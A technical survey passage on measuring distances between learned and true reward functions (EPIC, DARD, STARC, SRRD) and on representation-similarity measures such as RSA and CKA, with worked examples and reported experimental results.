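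Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case of shaping in which every state has potential c/(γ − 1). This is safe only if the task never ends. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that in tasks that end, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policies only if all final states have a potential of zero. A constant bonus violates that condition, and an agent that earns an extra reward of 1 per step may put off finishing.

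Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies, and that no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to do so in general. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the proof assumes nothing about the environment or the original reward. In a particular environment, other changes can also preserve the optimal policies.

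A learned reward therefore has to be right only up to a positive scale and one arbitrary number per state. Training data may leave even more undetermined. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a reward model that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this model goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst state. Watching the agent in the original environment would not reveal the error, which is one reason to compare the reward functions directly. Another reason is that an agent can fail because its training went wrong, even though the reward was right.

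Equivalent rewards can still differ in how easily an agent learns from them. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses an agent that must reach a goal without stepping into lava. In one of its shaping rewards, the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance. Halfway to the goal, the agent receives at most 0.12 from shaping for a step towards the goal but 0.5 for a step into the lava, because the lava ends the episode and the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0. The discounted total from shaping over a whole episode is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, so the best policy is unaffected, but an agent early in training may well learn from that 0.5 to step into the lava.

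### Cancelling the shaping

The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* or EPIC, has two steps. The first converts each reward to a canonical form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)].

E is the average over S and S′, drawn independently from one distribution over states, and A, drawn from a distribution over actions. The second term is γ times the average reward for leaving s′, the third is the average reward for leaving s, and the last is γ times the overall average. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both the reward for every step out of s and the average of those rewards by 1, so subtracting the average removes the change. The term for s′ removes the effect of its potential in the same way, and the last term removes what is left.

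In the house, with both states equally likely, the shaped reward averages 1.5 for leaving cold, −2.5 for leaving warm and −0.5 overall. The step from cold to warm becomes

3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5.

The original reward gives 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25, which is also 0.5. Both rewards have the canonical values −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for the four transitions.

The second step takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical forms, which removes the effect of any positive scale. It needs a *coverage distribution*, which sets how much each transition counts. If all transitions count equally, the EPIC distance between the two house rewards is 0. Without the first step, their correlation would be 0.6 and their distance 0.45.

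The EPIC distance does not depend on how the environment responds to actions, so it can reveal differences between rewards that a trained agent would not. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards for a small grid whose best routes are identical if the agent always moves where it intends. The distance between these rewards is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under one of the rewards incurs a small penalty to stay away from a cliff.

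### Searching for the nearest equivalent reward

Another approach, suggested by optimal rescaling, is to search all the rewards equivalent to the learned one, across every scale and potential, for the one closest to the true reward. Gleave and colleagues tested this *nearest-point distance* as a baseline. A fit with two free scales can collapse, so the baseline keeps the true reward fixed and divides the result by the distance that a reward of zero would get.

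In principle, the nearest-point distance between equivalent rewards is 0. In a continuous environment, though, the potential is itself a neural network, and training may not find the best one. Gleave and colleagues tested this on a task in which an agent accelerates along a line to reach the origin. One reward gave 1 near the origin, and an equivalent one added shaping based on the distance from it. The EPIC distance between them was less than 0.001, while the nearest-point estimate was 0.58. In higher-dimensional tasks the estimate often exceeded 1, its theoretical maximum. For 25 comparisons, a quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds, while the nearest-point search took more than eight hours, twice as long as training agents on the rewards.

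A simpler baseline, the Pearson distance between the total rewards of episodes, gave 0.56 for the same pair because the agent started from random positions and shaping adds a different amount to the total for each starting position.

### From distance to regret

The main theorem of Gleave and colleagues connects EPIC to behaviour. If D is the distance between the true reward R and the learned one, then in a finite environment

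regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two optimal policies do. K must be large enough that no transition, at any time step, is more than K times as likely under either policy as in the coverage distribution. If one of these policies makes some transition with probability 0.2 at one step and the coverage distribution gives it probability 0.001, then K is at least 200. If the coverage distribution omits the transition, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee.

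A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward, even when the environment's dynamics change, as long as the coverage condition still holds. Most comparisons between learned and known variables have no such theorem. For example, a correlation of 0.99 between the code and the temperature does not bound how much worse the demand forecast would become if a thermometer replaced the code.

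However, the bound's numerical value is rarely useful by itself. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, so that returns lie between −100 and 100. The bound is then 1,600KD. Even with K = 1, it allows the largest possible loss, 200, at any distance above 0.125. With uniform coverage of a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 40,000, and the distance would then have to be below about 0.000003 for the bound to rule anything out. The theorem guarantees that regret goes to zero with the distance, but experiments are needed to show whether a distance of 0.05 is good enough in practice.

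### The Mirage test

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models, two of them by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from demonstrations together with a policy that imitates them. They also wrote a reward by hand, *Mirage*, to make the distances fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it is higher than the reward at the true goal. The spot is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall and off the best route.

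They computed each distance with transitions from an agent moving at random, from an expert, and from a mixture that switches between the two within an episode. They then trained new agents on each reward and measured the agents' returns under the true reward.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | −5.2 |
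| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | < 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order under all three kinds of coverage, and the two rewards with small distances trained good agents. The nearest-point distance varied much more with coverage. It put the states-only adversarial reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward under random exploration, but only twice as far under expert behaviour.

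Mirage had a smaller distance than any learned reward under both random and expert coverage, yet agents trained on it failed almost as badly as those trained on the worst of the others. The expert almost never goes near the false goal. Random exploration reaches it occasionally, which probably explains why the 95% interval for the distance under random coverage ran from 0.003 to 0.035. The distance clearly showed the problem only under a mixture of the two, because the expert's moves took the agent round the wall and the random ones took it off the route.

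The failure is consistent with the theorem. An agent trained on Mirage heads for the false goal, so it makes transitions that the expert's data almost never contain, and K is enormous. But the condition is hard to check in practice because it concerns the best policy for the *learned* reward, and the reason for using a distance was to avoid training that policy.

Making the coverage as broad as possible is not enough either. In another test, Gleave and colleagues drew states and next states independently, which mostly produced physically impossible jumps. Mirage again scored below 0.001, while the good reward learned from labels scored 0.398. The researchers recommend broad coverage of *plausible* transitions, but if nobody planted the flaw in a reward, nobody knows where the false goal is. Training an agent on the reward searches for such places, and in this maze it found one that random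 exploration mostly missed.

### Impossible transitions

EPIC's first step has the same weakness as the test with impossible jumps. It averages over next states drawn independently of the current state, so a reward model has to score impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across the room. Gleave and colleagues accept this because such a transition might become possible in another environment. But the training data contain no such transitions, so a learned model's output on them can be arbitrary.

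*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) proposes the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to choose the next states. In the terms for leaving s and s′, the next states are ones that can follow s and s′ respectively. In simulated physical tasks with learned rewards, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents much better than the baselines did.

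DARD can still depend on rewards for impossible transitions, because its last term pairs states that can follow s with states that can follow s′, and the agent may be unable to get from one to the other. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a world with three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. In that world, two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance, although every policy is equally good under both.

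### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances for a given environment, called *Standardised Reward Comparison* (STARC) metrics. Once the environment is fixed, reward can also be redistributed among an action's possible outcomes without changing how policies rank, as long as the expected reward stays the same. For example, if switching on a faulty heater warms the house half the time, a reward of 2 when it works and 0 when it doesn't has the same expected value as a reward of 1 either way. Two rewards rank all policies identically in an environment exactly when they differ only by such redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling.

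1. *Canonicalise.* Convert each reward to a form that removes shaping and redistribution.
2. *Normalise.* Divide the result by its size, as measured by some norm, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. *Measure.* Take a distance between the two normalised rewards.

A convenient canonical form uses any fixed policy π, even a random one. Let V(s) be the return of π from state s. The canonical value of action a in state s is then

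E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where S′ follows the environment's own dynamics. This is the extra return from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Changing the policy gives a different STARC metric, but each one is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues want a distance between reward functions to be *sound* and *complete*. Both properties concern an agent that switches to a policy at least as good under the learned reward. A distance is sound if the loss in true return is never more than a constant times the distance times the range between the best and worst possible true returns. It is complete if, for every pair of rewards, some such switch loses at least another constant times the same product. Soundness makes a small distance sufficient for low regret, and completeness makes it necessary.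 All STARC metrics have both properties, and any other distance with both differs from them only by bounded factors.

EPIC is not sound in this sense. Suppose sunny and rainy days are equally likely, and a heating controller earns 10 if the next day is sunny and loses 10 if it rains. It also earns 1 for having the heating on and loses 1 for having it off. A learned reward has the weather part right but the heating part reversed. The canonical step changes neither reward. Their correlation is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, so the EPIC distance is only 0.1. If the weather reward were 100 instead of 10, the distance would be 0.01. But the controller cannot influence the weather, so the best policy under the learned reward is the worst one under the true reward. A STARC metric averages the weather part away, leaving a reward and its exact negative, which are as far apart as possible.

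EPIC's regret bound still holds in this case, but it is proportional to the size of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on the weather. The controller could therefore lose all the reward it can affect and still be within the bound. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be judged relative to what the agent could have gained, which seems right for a fixed environment. Someone who doesn't know where the agent will operate has a reason to prefer EPIC, because in another environment the agent may be able to influence the part of the reward that is largest. Skalse and colleagues answer that one can use the dynamics of whatever environment the agent will face, but this requires a new calculation for each environment.

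Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment, because regret is always zero when the agent's actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance within one environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same metrics in a theoretical study of what demonstrations can determine about a reward.

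### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested their metrics on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they computed 223 measures and the regret between optimal policies.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, root-mean-square norm | 0.856 |
| STARC, mean absolute value as the norm | 0.873 |

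STARC's canonical form gave a higher correlation than EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and distance. The choice of norm could matter even more than the choice of canonical form. With norms based on the largest value instead of the usual ones, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052. These results come from small, random environments in which exact calculation is possible.

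In a continuous environment the metric has to be estimated from samples, and Skalse and colleagues found a serious error in their estimates. They compared several rewards for a simulated robot arm with the true one, on a scale from 0 to 2. An equivalent reward with random shaping should have scored 0 but scored about 0.9. A reward with a second, smaller peak scored 1.26, a random one 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71. They suggest that the error arises because the estimate adds up absolute differences, so sampling noise never cancels. The rewards are still in the correct order, so the estimate can be used to choose between them, but it does not preserve the guarantee, because someone who obtained 0.9 for a new reward could not tell whether it was equivalent to the true one.

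### When most transitions are missing

Often the only data available is a record of the rewards for some transitions, with no reward function to query. A walker on a 10 by 10 grid who can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of the at least 10,000 transitions that EPIC would average over. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that part of the shaping remains when transitions are missing, because the sample-based formula divides the sum of the available rewards by the number there would be with complete data. In a simulation with eight states, they shaped one reward in 1,000 random ways and computed the canonical value of a single transition, which should be the same every time. Its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

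Their alternative, the *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD), averages over the next states that occur in the data and adds further terms to cancel the shaping this leaves behind. They prove that its largest possible shaping error, relative to the size of the rewards, is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes that the data contain nearly all the steps that follow the environment's dynamics, and compares only worst cases. In their grid experiments, SRRD still gave distances much closer to zero for equivalent rewards. When movement was restricted to neighbouring squares, EPIC did barely better than a Pearson distance with no canonical step.

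They also used the distances to identify which of several agents had produced a recorded reward, in 28 combinations of environment and reward type. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. The gain tended to be larger where they had deliberately added potential shaping. For example, with hand-written rewards for a simulated ball that must reach a target while avoiding moving obstacles, accuracy rose from 47.3% with EPIC to 55.2% with SRRD. With learned rewards, the gain was often only a point or two.

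Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing V for STARC can take as much compute as training a policy. It does take a lot of compute in large environments, but V is needed for only one fixed policy, which can be random, so STARC doesn't require searching for a good policy.

### EPIC in recent use

Researchers still use EPIC in its original form. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to show that fine-tuning brought the rewards computed by vision-language models closer to the true ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it, and the language model then revises it. On robot-arm tasks, the resulting rewards had EPIC distances of 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But among the generated rewards,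 the distance had almost no relation to how well the trained agents did, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of locomotion and reaching tasks.

Narrow coverage may be part of the explanation, since the transitions came only from competent policies, the same kind of data under which Mirage looked perfect. The agents also had limited training, whereas the theorem concerns optimal policies, and the lava example shows that even equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to learn from. EPIC also gives no lower bound on regret, so an agent trained on a distant reward can still perform well. Here, the distance separated reasonable rewards from random ones but did not help in choosing among the reasonable ones.

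Most applications have no true reward to compare with. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares a reward with a person's preferences between recorded episodes. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines the score as the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the number of pairs, with a correction for ties. Agreement on nine pairs out of ten gives 0.8. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient even where the true reward is known, because training agents would take too much computation, and argues that the coefficient checks the ranking of all the episodes instead of only the best.

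Because the coefficient uses only the order of the returns, positive scaling doesn't affect it. Shaping can change it if the episodes start in different states. The coefficient also depends on which episodes the person sees, so Mirage gets a perfect score if none of them goes near the false goal.

All these measures compare the values of reward functions, not how models compute them. One model might detect whether the house is warm from a thermometer in the camera's view, and another from whether the occupants are wearing sweaters. If the two give the same rewards on every transition in the coverage distribution, their distance is zero. The comparison would reveal the difference only if it included a case such as someone putting on a sweater in a warm house.

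## Centered kernel alignment and other measures of representation similarity

Regression, matching and reward distances all need a known variable or a true reward, which researchers usually lack when they compare two layers of a network, or a network with a brain. They have two representations of the same inputs, often with different numbers of codes and no obvious way to pair the codes. Representation-similarity measures therefore compare how the two representations arrange the inputs relative to one another. If Monday and Tuesday are close together in one electricity network and both are far from Saturday, a high score means that roughly the same is true in the other network.

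We can use the same measures to compare a representation with known variables by treating the variables as the second representation. Unlike R², the score then depends on how much each code and each variable varies.

### Tables of distances and tables of dot products

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For n inputs, it computes an n × n table of the distances between inputs in each representation, then correlates the entries of the two tables. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) uses Euclidean distances and Spearman's correlation. Other versions use Pearson's correlation or a different distance, and Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) review them in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*. For the five days of the electricity network, the ten distances between temperatures range from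 5 to 20 degrees, and the ten distances between codes range from 0.3 to 2.1. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.96.

One common version fills the table with correlations between the codes for one input and the codes for another. This is risky when each code has an arbitrary zero. Adding 100 to a single code on every day makes every pair of days almost perfectly correlated without changing the information in the codes. Subtracting each code's mean across days first avoids the problem.

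*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. After subtracting each code's mean, let K_ij be the dot product of the codes for inputs i and j, and let L_ij be the same for the second representation. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

Centered kernel alignment ranges from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), and noted that the linear version equals the RV coefficient, a statistic from the 1970s. Nonlinear versions replace the dot product with another similarity function, or kernel, but this made little difference in most of the paper's experiments.

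In the four-day example with standardised temperature T and humidity H, day 1 has a dot product of 2 with itself, 0 with days 2 and 3, and −2 with day 4. The rotated codes give the same values. For days 1 and 4, for instance, 1.4 × (−1.4) + 0.2 × (−0.2) = −2. The two tables of dot products are identical, so CKA is 1.

RSA and CKA use nearly the same information. The squared distance between inputs i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij, and centring the rows and columns of the table of these distances leaves −2K_ij. CKA is therefore the cosine between two centred tables of squared distances. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) gives the corresponding result for a distance based on the same tables. RSA with Pearson's correlation subtracts only one overall mean from each table, and usually uses unsquared distances.

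CKA is a cosine, so 1 − CKA can violate the triangle inequality, as 1 − r can. Williams and colleagues proposed using the arccosine of CKA instead, which satisfies the inequality.

### Which changes affect the score

CKA stays the same if you shift each code, rotate or reflect all the codes together, or rescale them all by the same factor. Reordering the codes is a special case of rotation or reflection. The table gives the CKA between T and H and altered versions of them.

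| Change | Codes | CKA with T and H |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | T + 5, H − 2 | 1 |
| Rotation | 0.8T + 0.6H, 0.8H − 0.6T | 1 |
| Common scale | 3T, 3H | 1 |
| Separate scales | T, 3H | 0.78 |
| Duplication | T and nine copies of H | 0.78 |
| Mixing | T, (T + H)/√2 | 0.82 |
| Loss of a variable | T | 0.71 |

Tripling H has the same effect as storing nine copies of it, because both multiply its contribution to every dot product by nine. In both cases a linear regression recovers T and H exactly. Only the representation in the last row has lost information, but it scores not much lower than the three above it.

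A measure that is invariant both to rotations and to rescaling each dimension separately is invariant to every invertible linear map, since any such map is a rotation followed by a separate rescaling of each dimension and another rotation. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge a case for this broader invariance, because the next layer can compensate for an invertible linear map, but they give two reasons against it.

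Their first reason for not using a measure that ignores invertible linear maps is a theorem. If the inputs' codes are linearly independent in each of two representations, an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other, so such a measure gives both the same score. Many image networks have layers wide enough for this to happen. The second reason is that gradient descent is sensitive to scale. It learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different random starting weights tend to share their highest-variance directions.

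The second reason is about how networks learn, so it does not show that a low-variance code is unimportant in a trained network, where the next layer may give that code a large weight. A low CKA between two language models, like a low MCC, does not contradict the theorem of Roeder and colleagues.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures by training ten copies of an image classifier from different starting weights and, for each layer, looking for the most similar layer in another copy. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best version of canonical correlation. The width of the layers in this kind of network may explain much of the gap, since every measure did reasonably well on transformers, whose layers all had the same width. Matching layers is also a different task from determining whether a layer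 encodes a particular variable.

### CKA with one reference variable

To see what CKA does with known variables, it helps to rewrite it using covariances. If x_ia is the value of code a for input i, and y_ib the value of code b in the other representation, the numerator is

Σ K_ij L_ij = Σ over a, b of (Σ over i of x_ia y_ib)².

The numerator is, up to a factor that cancels, the sum of the squared covariances between every code in one representation and every code in the other. The two sums under the square root have the same form, but pair each representation with itself.

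With a single code x and a single variable y, each sum has only one term:

CKA = cov(x, y)² / √(var(x)² × var(y)²) = cov(x, y)² / (var(x) var(y)) = r².

For two single variables, linear CKA equals the R² of a regression. It is 0.984 for the electricity network's temperature code. The faulty reading on the sixth day, which lowered r to 0.17, would lower CKA to 0.03.

CKA and R² differ when there is one reference variable and several codes. Because CKA ignores rotation, we can rotate the codes to their *principal components*, which are uncorrelated coordinates ordered by variance. Let λᵢ be the variance of component i and rᵢ its correlation with the reference variable, which we scale to variance 1.

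1. The covariance of component i with the reference variable is rᵢ√λᵢ, so the numerator is the sum of λᵢrᵢ².
2. The components are uncorrelated with one another, so pairing the representation with itself gives the sum of λᵢ².
3. Pairing the reference variable with itself gives 1.

Therefore

CKA = Σ λᵢrᵢ² / √(Σ λᵢ²).

A regression on uncorrelated predictors has R² = Σ rᵢ². R² weights these terms equally, while CKA weights each one by the variance of its component.

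Suppose one code is the temperature, with variance 1, and the other is an independent nuisance with three times the standard deviation, so its variance is 9. The temperature has a correlation of 1 with the first code and 0 with the second. R² is 1, but

CKA = (1 × 1 + 9 × 0)/√(1² + 9²) = 1/√82 = 0.11.

The nuisance would score 9/√82 = 0.99. Standardising the two codes first raises the temperature's score to 0.71, but this works only because each code contains a single variable. If the network had rotated the codes by 45 degrees, both would have variance 5, so standardising would rescale them equally and leave the temperature's CKA at 0.11.

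CKA can be low even without a large nuisance. If a representation has 100 components of equal variance, its CKA with any variable that a regression recovers perfectly is 1/√100 = 0.1.

For a single reference variable, CKA cannot exceed R², because each term of CKA is the corresponding term of R² multiplied by a weight, λᵢ/√(Σ λᵢ²), that is at most 1. If CKA with the temperature is 0.9, a regression on the same data explains at least 90% of the temperature's variance. A CKA of 0.1, however, gives almost no information about whether the network has learned the temperature.

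### High scores with a variable missing

With several reference variables, CKA can also be too high. Suppose the variables are temperature, with a standard deviation of 10 °C, and wind speed, with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, and the two are independent. Their variances are 100 and 1. A representation that keeps the temperature and loses the wind entirely has

CKA = 100²/(√(100² + 1²) × 100) = 0.99995.

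The R² values are 1 for temperature and 0 for wind. If we record the wind in centimetres per second, its variance becomes 10,000 and CKA drops to 0.01, although neither the network nor the weather has changed. Reference variables in different units therefore need standardising before CKA is computed. Standardising them in this example gives a CKA of 0.71.

If we delete a representation's smallest principal components and compare the result with the original, CKA is the square root of the share of Σ λᵢ² that remains, where λᵢ is the variance of component i. Squaring the variances makes the largest ones dominate the sum. For example, if there are 768 components and λᵢ is proportional to 1/i, keeping only the first 23 preserves 52% of the variance, but CKA is still 0.99.

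Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 dimensions per layer. They started with the components that explained the least variance, and trained a linear probe on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each measure, they recorded how many components they could delete before the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two copies of BERT trained from different starting weights. With nothing deleted, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

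| Measure | Components deleted by that point | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

By the time CKA detected the damage, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Weighted canonical correlation failed a different test, because it placed layer 7 of one copy of BERT further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues also ranked representations by their distance from the one with the best probe accuracy. CKA tracked differences in accuracy best across layers (rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two tasks) but worst across deletions (0.75, against 0.86 and 0.87 for the other two measures).

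Optimising a representation for a high score can exploit the same weakness. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted artificial data to maximise their similarity scores with brain recordings. The resulting data could score highly without encoding the animals' task variables in the way the recordings did, and CKA was especially prone to this.

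### Outliers and deliberate manipulation

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derive a limit for the CKA between a representation and a copy in which a group of points is shifted by a distance c. As c grows, the shift accounts for almost all the variance in the copy, which effectively becomes a binary variable recording which points moved. The CKA between the original and the copy therefore approaches the CKA between the original and that variable, and the formula for one reference variable gives this limit.

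As one of n points moves farther away, CKA approaches about √d/n if the point started at a typical distance from the mean, where d is the effective number of dimensions, (Σ λᵢ)²/Σ λᵢ². With 10,000 inputs and d = 25, moving a single point far enough reduces CKA from 1 to about 0.0005.

Shifting the representations of a whole group of images can sharply lower CKA without affecting what the network can do. Davari and colleagues shifted one class of images in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted layers fell close to 0, but the same linear classifier still sorted more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. Shifting a single image had the same effect on CKA, but only at much larger distances.

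They also trained a classifier to produce chosen patterns of CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the original ones. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike, and 85.4% when they made them all look different. Other versions, whose plots of CKA between layers resembled a Christmas tree or a goblin, had accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network whose layers all looked alike, part of one class had moved far from the other images, which is consistent with the theorem.

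Ordinary training does not optimize for a particular CKA value, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter these transformations. But outliers also occur naturally. They cite earlier work in which a few dominant images caused the high CKA between late layers of large networks. Recomputing CKA without the most extreme inputs is an easy way to check for this effect.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

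Two networks can also have similar tables because the inputs themselves resemble each other. Dark photographs resemble each other, for example, and the first layers of almost any network preserve much of that resemblance. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding so much noise to the weights of a trained image classifier that little of its training should survive. On 20 photographs, the CKA between the two networks' first layers was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the trained classifier and a version fine-tuned on similar photographs, even though these two should have much more in common.

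Their correction uses a third table, which contains the dot products between the raw inputs. It subtracts the best-fitting multiple of this input table from each network's table, adjusts the remainders slightly to keep them valid as kernels, and then computes CKA on them. CKA dropped to 0.43 for the random pair and to 0.72 for the trained pair.

In a larger test, they compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs trained on two different collections of photographs. For each of the network's eight blocks of layers, they counted how many trained pairs scored clearly higher than the random ones. The correction raised the average share from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, corrected CKA identified every trained pair and ordinary CKA identified none. Neither worked in the last four blocks, perhaps because the two collections contain different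 kinds of objects, which the later layers would represent differently.

The correction matters most for comparisons across different sets of inputs. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on several languages and checked whether it changed less for languages closer to its original training data. The rank correlation between this closeness and CKA was −0.23, the wrong direction, before the correction and 0.72 after it. When they used similarity on familiar images to predict similarity in accuracy on distorted ones, the correction produced only a tiny gain, from 0.139 to 0.145. They expect CKA with and without the correction to lead to the same conclusions for networks tested on a single kind of data.

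The correction can also remove the structure a researcher is looking for. If the electricity network takes cloud cover as an input and a layer copies it, the layer encodes cloud cover, but the correction would subtract much of that structure. Cui and colleagues make a similar point about neuroscience, where the structure of the inputs may be part of what an experiment is meant to study.

### CKA as average agreement between decoders

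Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, defend CKA by connecting it to regression. They show that CKA and canonical correlation both measure how closely the best linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over many decoding tasks.

We can derive the numerator of CKA by comparing how two representations predict random targets. We assign each input i an independent random target zᵢ with mean 0 and variance 1, then fit a linear regression from each representation to these targets, with a strong penalty on large weights. The weights are then proportional to the covariances between the codes and the targets, so the prediction for input i is proportional to Σ_j K_ij z_j for the first representation and Σ_j L_ij z_j for the second. We multiply the two predictions for each input, sum over the inputs, and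 average over the random targets. Products of different targets average to zero, which leaves Σ_ij K_ij L_ij. With no penalty, the same steps give the sum of the squared canonical correlations.

This also explains why CKA favours high-variance components. A readout with small weights can't amplify a weak signal. If whatever reads the representation is noisy, or has similarly limited weights, a low-variance variable is harder to use and should count for less in the comparison.

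But agreement on the average task does not guarantee agreement on a particular one. The representation that had lost the wind agreed almost perfectly with the full set of variables when averaged over random targets, yet it could not predict wind speed at all. Someone who has wind measurements can regress them on the representation directly instead of averaging over irrelevant tasks.

Linear readouts also miss some structure. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that none of the usual measures is well suited to strongly curved representations. If a network arranges the days of the year in a circle, for example, the straight-line distance between January and July is measured across the middle of the circle, where there are no days.

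### Benchmarks and variants

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), the most extensive comparison so far, ran 24 measures through six tests on language, image and graph networks. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, and no measure did well everywhere. The best measure for images counts how many nearest neighbours the two representations share for each input.

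One of the six tests comes close to testing which variables a network has learned. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial clue to the training data, such as a marker that revealed the right answer, and varied how reliable it was. A good measure should give higher similarity to networks trained with equally reliable clues than to networks whose clues differed in reliability. In the detailed results, which cover one dataset and one network each for graphs, images and text, CKA separated the groups perfectly for graphs and images, with a score of 1.00, but scored only 0.38 for the text network, BERT. The best measures for BERT scored 0.64.

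The name CKA covers several calculations. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) found 12 variants in five published software packages. They differ in the kernel, the method of estimation and whether the result is a cosine or an angle. The variants gave widely different scores for the same two datasets, and no simple conversion makes them agree. Some variants correct for small samples, and without this correction the score can be too high (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

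### When the choice of measure might not matter

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) argues that for some networks the choice between regression and matching makes little difference. The paper considers two networks that solve the same task, which is hard enough that a layer must use many of its units. It proves that if an affine map relates the two networks at both that layer and the next, the units the task requires must match one to one, up to scale. This is because each unit applies a nonlinear function to its own value. If one network's representation were rotated relative to the other's, the nonlinearity would bend the two in different directions, and no affine map could relate the next layers.

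A second theorem extends the match to earlier layers, but only for networks with no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks and brains meet this condition. In transformers, the match between units does not extend to the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to.

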